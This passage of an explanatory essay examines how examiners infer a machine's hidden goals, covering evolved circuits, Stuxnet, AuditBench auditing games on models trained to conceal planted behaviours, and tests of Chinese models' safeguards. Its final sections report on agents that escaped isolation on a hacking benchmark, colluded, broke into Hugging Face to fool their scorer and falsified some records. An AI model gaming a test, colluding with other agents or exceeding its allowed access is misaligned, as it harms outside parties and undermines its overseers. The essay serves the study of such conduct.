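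The simulator also shows that prediction doesn't always require understanding. Its builders knew what one transistor does and how all of them connect, and that was enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour. With a similar copy of the vessel, the harbour master could present it with a simulated warship, see whether it attacked, and start again. He would still have to think of the right situations to try, since the copy would contain any combination locks in the original. He would also need a simulated harbour. Jonas and Kording's simulator ran more than a thousand times slower than the real chip and had no working joystick, so nobody could play the games on it.

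### A circuit that nobody designed

A wiring diagram is enough to simulate a machine only if the machine's parts interact solely through the wires. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a working circuit whose parts also interact in other ways.

Thompson wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This is easy with a clock, but he provided neither a clock nor any components outside the chip. The circuit had to fit into 100 cells, and software could change each cell's connections and function. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, around 100,000 times faster than the tones vary. Many people thought it couldn't be done.

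Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with random designs and repeatedly modifies and recombines the better ones. A computer loaded fifty random configurations onto the real chip, scored each by how different its outputs were for the two tones, regardless of how the circuit worked, and produced the next fifty from them. None of the first fifty could do the task. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it perfectly, as far as he could see on an oscilloscope. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

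Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. A program held a randomly chosen cell's output at a constant value, kept it there if the circuit still worked, and moved on to another cell. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these cells constant severely damaged the circuit's performance even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

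Engineers who later studied the circuit were even more puzzled, because they could find no activity anywhere in it during a pulse. Yet it told the tones apart by the length of each pulse, and did so within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced this. The engineers guessed that a small electric charge was slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon.

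The circuit's behaviour also depended on conditions that a normal digital design would tolerate. Warming the chip with a 60-watt bulb, or cooling it by opening the laboratory windows, shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. When Thompson loaded the same configuration onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%.

Thompson's circuit is a real machine that works on a principle no engineer knew, including Thompson himself. He knew what the circuit was for only because he had written the test. Someone who found it might work out its function by playing tones to it, but would learn very little from its wiring.

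Thompson's explanation was that human designers have to break a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because otherwise they could not understand their own work, whereas an evolutionary algorithm does not need to. These restrictions also help an examiner. If the vessel's engineers wrote a search routine and a separate table of scores, the examiner can read the reward function directly and check whether the routine picks the highest score or the lowest. That would distinguish the competent guard from the incompetent accomplice, which watching could never do. If an automatic process produced the controls by selecting for results, there may be no such table to find. Researchers have trouble interpreting the insides of language models for the same reason.

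### How analysts found Stuxnet's target

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is a much more encouraging case. Analysts could see that it interfered with industrial controllers, but at first nobody knew whose controllers it was meant to attack.

Experiments didn't help, because the worm did nothing unless it found one particular configuration. Langner (2011), in *Cracking Stuxnet, a 21st-century cyber weapon*, recalled infecting laboratory equipment with it and getting no response. Moore had shown that this kind of combination lock is very hard to open from outside. But the code had to contain a description of the target configuration, so analysts could read the combination there.

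| Clue in the code | What analysts matched it to | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A particular model of industrial controller and communications module | A commercial product line | Any plant with the same equipment |
| Motor drives from a Finnish or an Iranian maker, running at 807 to 1,210 Hz | The few known uses of such fast drives, including uranium enrichment | Other high-speed processes |
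| Groups of 164 devices | The 164 centrifuges in each cascade at Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant | Whether the number was a coincidence |
| A division of the 164 into 15 stages | The layout of a cascade at Natanz | Why the order of the stages was roughly reversed |

The security company Symantec understood the drives only after a Dutch expert on the controllers' communications standard answered a public appeal, and it thanked him in *Stuxnet breakthrough* in November 2010. A drive controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its power supply. Very few industries need frequencies this high, so a conveyor belt in a packaging plant was an unlikely target. The United States restricted exports of efficient drives above 600 Hz because they can be used for uranium enrichment. Symantec admitted that its analysts weren't experts in industrial control and asked readers what else might run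 at such speeds. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, agreed that centrifuges were a possible target but cautioned that drives of this type had many other uses.

Langner's team started with the calls to standard system functions, the parts of the code they already understood. They then tried to relate the timers and data to what he called "target theories". Most reported infections were in Iran and the sabotage looked expensive, so Langner thought there were two serious candidates, the Bushehr nuclear power plant and the Natanz enrichment plant. He telephoned centrifuge and power-plant experts among his clients and compared what they knew with the code. The number 164 stood out, so he searched the scientific literature and found that it was the number of centrifuges in a cascade, a set connected in stages to enrich uranium. The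 Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* gives the same figure in its summary of international inspectors' reports.

The stages matched in more detail. In 2006 the head of Iran's nuclear programme said on television that each cascade had 15 stages, and scientists used this and other details he gave to calculate how many centrifuges belonged in each stage. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) compared their calculation with the grouping in the code. The two were nearly mirror images. The largest stage, with 24 centrifuges, was fifth in the calculation and tenth in the code. Langner advised investigators to look mainly at a program's data, which had given him more striking evidence than its instructions.

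A match this specific is strong evidence. Suppose code aimed at some other plant had a one in 200 chance (an invented figure) of using groups of 164. Finding groups of 164 would then multiply the odds in favour of Natanz by about 200, or 23 decibans, compared with two thirds of a deciban from three days of watching the vessel circle.

But all of these clues depended on facts from outside the code. If inspectors had never visited Natanz and no official had described it on television, analysts could not have connected the number 164 to the plant. They also knew the type of machine, since Stuxnet ran on commercial controllers whose instructions they could decode. In Turing's terms, they knew the type of cipher and needed only the key. Even so, the work took Langner's team several weeks and included several dead ends. One part of the code was unfinished. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier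 Available* reports that this part was written for six groups of 164 devices, but that its exact purpose can't be stated definitely.

Engineers could try the same approach on the harbour vessel. If its memory contains coordinates, they can look them up on a chart, and if it contains a recording of a ship's engine, the navy may be able to identify the ship. A table of unlabelled numbers that match nothing in the harbour would not help them much.

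### Weapons built from commercial parts

Captured weapons have been fairly easy to understand for a similar reason. In 2025 Ukrainian intelligence analysed the V2U, a Russian attack drone that uses AI to find its target, and could identify its parts because they were commercial products. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet RT, quotes an adviser to Ukraine's president who counts the V2U and a new version of the Molniya drone among Russia's autonomous weapons. The adviser also said Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon.

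On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has attributed to a Russian drone with AI targeting. Investigators examined the wreckage from this attack and several others. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), they believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target.

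The drone's computer was a Jetson Orin from the American company Nvidia. It isn't sold in Russia, but resellers offer it, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026) reports that Ukraine's domestic intelligence service showed journalists two damaged units with recognisable components, and that Nvidia described the model as a cheap one for civilian robotics and machine vision.

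Identifying the computer therefore revealed almost nothing about what the drone would attack, since the same model of computer could steer a warehouse robot. The software was more useful. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found it unencrypted, with the object-recognition code still readable. Parts lists are easier to obtain. When Ukrainian analysts took apart a Geran-5, a small Russian cruise missile, they counted 93 foreign components, 52 of them American, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia's new mini cruise missile is packed with American technology*. Such a list may help someone cut off the supply of parts, but it doesn't help much in predicting where the next missile will go.

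Even if investigators can read a drone's code, they may be unable to make the most important prediction, which is what it will target. They can know which objects it recognises without knowing which one it will choose when a lorry and a fuel tank are both in view. Russia could also encrypt the next version, which might leave investigators with only the parts to examine.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

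Even with a complete, readable copy of the vessel's program, the engineers could not build an automatic checker that correctly determines, for every program, whether it would ever order an attack. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. The theorem covers every property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. Formally, let $\varphi_e$ be the function that program number $e$ computes, and let $S$ be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. Then no program can correctly decide, for every $e$, whether $\varphi_e$ is in $S$.

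The argument for attacks is short:

1. Suppose that the checker exists and is always right.
2. Take any program $P$, and write a new program that runs $P$ with its outputs disconnected and then orders an attack.
3. The new program orders an attack if $P$ eventually finishes, and otherwise never does.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $P$ finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every $P$.

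The theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't prevent people from knowing what a particular program will do, and the harbour master has just one to worry about. If nothing in that program can send a signal to the detonator, the engineers can establish that by reading it. They can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", which the theorem allows.

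The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to a real computer. As with Moore's sealed machines, limited memory makes a complete check possible in principle, but such a check is practical only for small programs or those whose designers kept the critical parts simple.

Observers can sometimes establish a lot about a particular machine without understanding it. The engineers couldn't explain the timing of Thompson's circuit, but they found that every pulse returned its logic to the same fixed state. They could therefore conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to work for months and then start to misbehave. They couldn't have learned this from any short test.

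What an inspection reveals depends largely on whether the maker wanted the program to be readable. An opponent can write a program that defeats the available checkers, and cryptographers have shown that some AI models can contain planted backdoors that no efficient test would find.

### Running code from an unknown sender

When engineers can't tell from the code what a program will do, they can run a copy and watch. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (Michael Hippke and John Learned, 2018) considers whether this would be safe with a message from another civilisation. People could print a short text or picture and look at it. A more complex message might need a computer to display or interpret it, and might itself be a program, perhaps an AI that offered to answer questions.

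Hippke and Learned argued that nobody could be certain in advance that such a message was harmless. Locking it in an isolated computer might not be enough, because an AI in the message might talk a guard into letting it out. They concluded that anyone unwilling to accept the risk would have to destroy the message.

Certainty is a very demanding standard, and Hippke and Learned were considering a program that might be far more capable than its examiners. The harbour vessel's software is probably not that capable. Running a copy on an isolated computer, with a simulated rudder and no detonator, would be much safer than towing a decoy tanker past the real vessel.

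## How often do examiners find a goal planted in an AI model?

If engineers read the harbour vessel's software and concluded that it was guarding the fuel pier, nobody could tell them whether they were right. AI researchers avoid this problem by having one group plant a goal in a model and another group, who don't know the goal, look for it. The first group then checks their answer. A success like the Stuxnet investigation shows that a method can work, but planting goals also shows how often it works, so it is the best available test of methods for examining a machine.

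### Auditing games

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran a game of this kind in 2025. They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the scoring's designers didn't intend, as the racing boat did by looping in a harbour. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

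Three successes out of four is encouraging, but it is consistent with any true success rate between about 20% and 99%. The result may also depend on the kind of secret. Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Human teams are hard to find, and a team that knows the planted goal can't repeat the test. Trenton Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with AI agents, which can investigate the same model any number of times. But researchers had only a handful of suitable models to test the agents on, too few to show which methods work in general.

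### The AuditBench models

AuditBench is a collection of 56 models for such agents to examine. Sheshadri and colleagues started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. They trained copies to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours.

Some of these are goals in the sense that matters to the harbour master. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tries to make users emotionally attached to it. Others are closer to habits, such as becoming much more excitable as a conversation goes on. A high score on AuditBench therefore reflects skill at finding such habits as well as goals.

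Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models to show each behaviour, varying two steps of the training. Half the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which PRISM-4 displayed it.

At that point many of the models confessed their planted goals when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They took conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote its answers to remove the confession. Half the models were trained only to imitate the rewritten answers. For the rest, the training also penalised the original confessions, and these models revealed their goals less often.

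The examiner was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could question each model freely and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them matched. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this test 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

### Tools for looking inside

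The white-box tools work on a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild these activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Many of the features respond to one recognisable subject, such as government regulation. Examiners can see which of these features are active while the model answers an innocent question.

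A probe is a simple classifier that examiners train on activations whose meaning they already know. Arghal and colleagues used one to reconstruct a model's internal map of the walls and goal in its grid. Probes are less useful for finding an unknown goal, because examiners need labelled examples of what they're looking for. AuditBench's comparison doesn't include probes.

Other tools translate activations into words. The logit lens shows which words the activations partway through the model would produce if the remaining steps were skipped. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer in ordinary sentences when asked about another model's activations.

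Examiners can also change the activations, which is called steering. They might calculate the average difference between a model's activations during honest and dishonest answers, add that difference to the activations while the model answers a new question, and see whether its answer changes.

Automated investigators choose and combine such tools. One of them, Petri, expands short instructions into long test conversations and picks out the most worrying or bizarre. Anthropic also uses an investigator in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2 and a second model scored them.

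### Success by tool

The three most successful tools in AuditBench used only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the examiner removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. In prefilling, the examiner writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Each method may get around training that taught the model to keep a secret only when it answers as the assistant.

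| Tool added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the same three tricks, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The helper was a second model that wrote many varied prompts and tried them all. Without the helper, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the investigations where it was available.

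Some tools hurt the agent's results by distracting it. Steering models toward honesty often made them admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. With Petri's summaries, the agent found deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, but it found concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

White-box tools helped only when the secret was easy to find:

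| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to keep quiet | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | Up 6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

Looking inside a model can help. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting with it, in eight with a sparse autoencoder and in 14 with an activation oracle. In other cases the agent missed a clue that the tool supplied. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A human expert or a stronger model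 might have followed up the clue.

Examiners may also do better if they have a copy of the model from before the secret training, which nobody has for the harbour vessel. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an agent the differences between a model's activations before and after such training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that could only ask questions.

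### Why some secrets are easier to find

How the models learned their behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by imitating examples. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and been penalised for confessing. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points for that group.

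Text completion with a helper found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of investigations of the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the rest. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will produce more of them when someone asks it to continue raw text. The examiner is in effect finding a written description of the secret, as if the harbour vessel's memory contained a memo headed "mission".

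An opponent has little reason to leave such a memo. A goal that a machine acquired by practising a task would probably be more like the ones learned from conversations, so the lower figures are the better guide. Even those figures may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that brief training on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a goal that developed throughout training might be spread more widely.

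### What a failed search is worth

Suppose examiners think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and they search for one but find nothing. If their method finds such loyalties 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm, the chance falls only to about 8%. If it finds them 87% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.5%. A clean report therefore means little unless the examiners know how often their method finds that kind of secret.

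Repeating the search helps less than one might expect, because the attempts aren't independent. If they were, at least one of sixteen attempts, each with a 22% chance of success, would succeed about 98% of the time. But the agent found concern for animal welfare nearly every time and scepticism about regulation hardly ever, so repeated attempts mostly find the same easily found secrets.

AuditBench is less informative about false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent has to make ten guesses whatever it sees, so it would also make ten about a model with no planted behaviour. *Distill to Detect* (2026) uses a stricter rule for the same investigator, which succeeds only if its final report names the exact preference, such as one for owls or for Fanta. The investigator still starts with more information than the harbour master has about the vessel, because its task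 is to find a preference of some kind.

### Official tests of Chinese models

When examiners study a rival's model, nobody can check whether their answer is right. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

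The first two results show weak defences. An agent that strangers can redirect is dangerous, but its actions depend on the stranger, so these results show little about what DeepSeek wanted it to do. The third result is closer to evidence of a goal, though CAISI could only count narratives its testers had thought to look for.

In CAISI's later test of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot, the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An examiner who tested it only in Spanish would have seen almost none of this agreement. Language is an obvious thing to vary, but a model could also respond to a name, a date or a phrase that nobody tries.

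CAISI's main findings on newer models have been mostly about what the models can do. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) reported on capability and cost. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, had mixed safeguards but possibly resisted hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the model's skill at cyberattacks and its lack of safeguards against them. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, between 64% and 100% of the time. They published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.

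None of these headline findings concerns a hidden goal, although NIST, CAISI's parent agency, lists evaluating adversaries' systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among CAISI's duties. AuditBench shows that such a search would be difficult even with access to the weights. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models have quickly become better at recognising tests, which may also be making the search harder.

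### Comparing the insides of two models

Examiners who don't know what to look for could compare an unfamiliar model with a familiar one and investigate the differences. This is difficult when the models have different architectures (sizes and internal layouts), because they don't store information in the same places. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a version of the sparse autoencoder to compare such models.

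They gave the same text to models A and B and recorded activations $x^A$ and $x^B$. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features from which it can rebuild both. Apart from an auxiliary term, its training minimises the total error

$$\lVert x^A - \hat{x}^A \rVert^2 + \lVert x^B - \hat{x}^B \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}^A$ and $\hat{x}^B$ are the rebuilt activations. An ordinary crosscoder tends to overlook what is peculiar to one model, because a feature that both models share reduces both errors at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into three parts. Features in the first help to rebuild only A, features in the second help to rebuild only B, and both models share the third.

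Researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model, using 100 million pairs of activations. One feature found only in Qwen concerned alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it answered with something like propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature, and more truthfully when they suppressed it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism that Qwen lacked, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority.

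Steering makes this evidence stronger than a correlation because the answers changed when the researchers changed the feature. In the microprocessor study, by contrast, a transistor's activity could track the screen's brightness without controlling it. The steering researchers also tried each feature in the other model, where it had almost no effect.

In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found another party-alignment feature in the DeepSeek model. This confirmation is only partly independent, because DeepSeek built that model from Qwen3 8B. They also found a feature that makes GPT-OSS-20B refuse requests for copyrighted text. This may be the more impressive result, because they had expected the political features from earlier research but hadn't known about the copyright one.

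The method produces many false leads. Most of the features it marked as exclusive didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers had to filter them and test the promising ones. The results also varied between training runs. The broad party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American one in four. Narrower features, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three, so a single comparison could easily miss a narrow hidden goal.

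### Does a slant reveal an intention?

A party-alignment feature does not prove what the model's maker intended, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where their features came from. Few people would infer from Llama's American exceptionalism that its developers had planted a secret loyalty to the United States. A model made in either country can pick up a slant from the text it learns from.

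Censorship law is another possible explanation for the Chinese models' behavior. *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), an earlier report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, described DeepSeek's model as censoring and manipulating information "pursuant to Chinese law." A company obeying a censorship law and a company with a covert plan would both produce a model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen Square. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the avoidance hardly helps to choose between the two explanations.

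If the developers slanted the model's answers only to obey the law, the slant should be confined to politically sensitive subjects, but if they planted a covert loyalty, the model might also leave a security flaw in code it writes for an American bank. Examiners would therefore learn more by comparing the code it writes for different customers than by asking it more questions about Taiwan.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argued that a company adopting a model also takes in the priorities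 and assumptions of the people who trained it, and found that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

AuditBench makes that warning plausible, since an ordinary conversation missed most of its planted behaviours. But the warning would be equally true of an American model, and failing to find a hidden goal isn't evidence that one exists. The committees worked from company documents, internal evaluation records, briefings (some of them classified) and existing research. These are good sources on how widely companies use the models, and the classified briefings may contain information about hidden behaviour that isn't public.

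One of the report's examples is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a different kind of danger, because the goal was the attacker's and the model need not have had one of its own.

### From language models to the harbour vessel

All the models in these studies are language models that share a basic design, the transformer, and learned largely from human writing. Even the comparison across architectures involved similar designs. The examiners knew how to feed each model text, where to record its activations and what its answers meant.

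The tools that did best in AuditBench would be useless on a vessel that has no language. Activation oracles would fail too, because training them requires internal states whose descriptions are already known. A crosscoder might work if the navy had a familiar vessel that could process the same camera footage, but training the crosscoder would take an enormous amount of that footage, and both vessels would have to run on neural networks.

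A sparse autoencoder is more promising because it needs no labels. If the harbour vessel runs on a neural network and engineers can work out how to run a copy, they could play it recordings of the harbour and look for features that respond to particular things. They might find one that becomes active whenever a tanker comes into view. They still wouldn't know whether the vessel protects tankers or attacks them, but they could strengthen the feature in a simulator and watch which way the simulated vessel turns.

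They still would not know how often this procedure gives the right answer. The navy could find out by running its own auditing game, with one team training vessels to map, guard or attack and another trying to identify each vessel's goal. The resulting success rate would apply to vessels the navy knows how to build.

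## What can its words and recorded reasoning show?

Suppose engineers discover that the harbour vessel runs on a language model, and that its memory holds a paragraph written before each manoeuvre. In one paragraph, the model wrote that it should stay in position until the tanker at the fuel pier leaves. This text is recorded reasoning, in which an AI model works through a task before acting. Unlike most other methods, reading it might suggest a goal that nobody in the harbour had thought of, but the harbour master would have to decide whether to believe the text.

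### An attack with no known motive

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a company server, collected credentials, and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

With the help of an AI model, the company used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out the order of the attack, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. It concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, probably using a framework built for security research. It didn't know which model the agents ran on, and it suggested no motive in its disclosure. Stolen credentials have so many uses that the thefts were little help in telling a spy from a blackmailer.

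The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills at the time. This suggested an obvious motive, stealing the solutions to the test, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave as the explanation.

### What the agents had written

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research then spent six days on site at OpenAI studying what the agents had written (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

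The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents discovered that they could leave each other messages in a software store they all used.

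Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. About two days later they broke into Hugging Face, which they would have had no reason to do if they only wanted the answers.

The agents' reasoning shows why they carried on. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified vulnerability to obtain the flag. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, OpenAI had not set up this check. Wijk and colleagues understood that the agents could have earned a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had.

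This false belief would have been very hard to discover from the agents' actions. An observer who assumed that the agents understood their situation might have concluded that they didn't care about passing the test, since they had the answers and weren't handing them in. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't separate a machine's goal from its mistakes, but here the agents had written both down. Their reasoning also suggests that if someone had convinced them that nobody would check how they got the flags, many would probably have submitted them and stopped, though nobody tested this.

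The investigators used an AI model to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive expressed in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or other agents' attempts, in a private dataset | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
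| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' attempts, so the obvious explanation was partly right. The two motives are hard to separate, because an agent reading another's attempt might want to know how the scorer had treated it. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but the agents' messages broadly support them, since by 10 July most of the messages were about ways to trick the scorer.

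One agent, which had given others hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be connected to the programs in the test. It sent agents to look, and when they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. We would expect this if its recorded reasoning accurately described its goal, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, and it may have run out of budget instead.

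Recorded reasoning can also include options that a machine considered and rejected, which a log of its actions would miss. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the other agents and dropped the plan after one vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). Such restraint was rare. Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined in anyway. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Hugging Face's log could not have shown whether the intruders knew the attack was out of bounds.

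Wanting to pass the test doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. One of them had a very large budget left and agreed to end its run early only after others pressed it to. It reasoned that its chance of passing might already be close to zero. It may have wanted to help, or thought it had nothing to lose. An OpenAI researcher also said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have taken requests as instructions. An agent that still expected to pass would behave differently depending on which explanation is right, but we can't tell which is from this agent's words.

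### Weaknesses of the investigation

About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small test, and they saw no evidence of agents planning to manipulate their recorded reasoning. But they could not rule out having missed larger falsifications.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and blocked even its own researchers from using it, so the investigators could only read what it had already written. They couldn't ask it questions or replay a decision with one fact changed.

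Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to a private repository with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Adopting the agents' point of view would make their motives look better than they were, so I expect it to distort the findings on deception and ethical doubts more than the finding about the scorer.

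Critics have objected that the investigation's scope was too narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreed questions also left out whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which someone trying to predict their behaviour would want to know.

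Some critics also argue that the investigation wasn't truly independent, because OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public and can decide whether to invite the same people next time. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had over a hundred. The investigators acknowledged that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. However, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more complete data when they pointed out gaps.

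OpenAI's own report is less useful for judging motives. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, it contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models, so readers can't check its interpretation against what the agents wrote.

The Decoder reports that METR had asked for much more in serious cases, including the ability to run the models involved, reproduce their behaviour in similar situations and search their training data. None of this was possible for the main model. The criticisms therefore seem most serious for predictions about what such agents would do elsewhere. The false belief about the scorer is better supported because it appears in both the transcripts and the messages.

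### Honest mistake, recklessness or concealment

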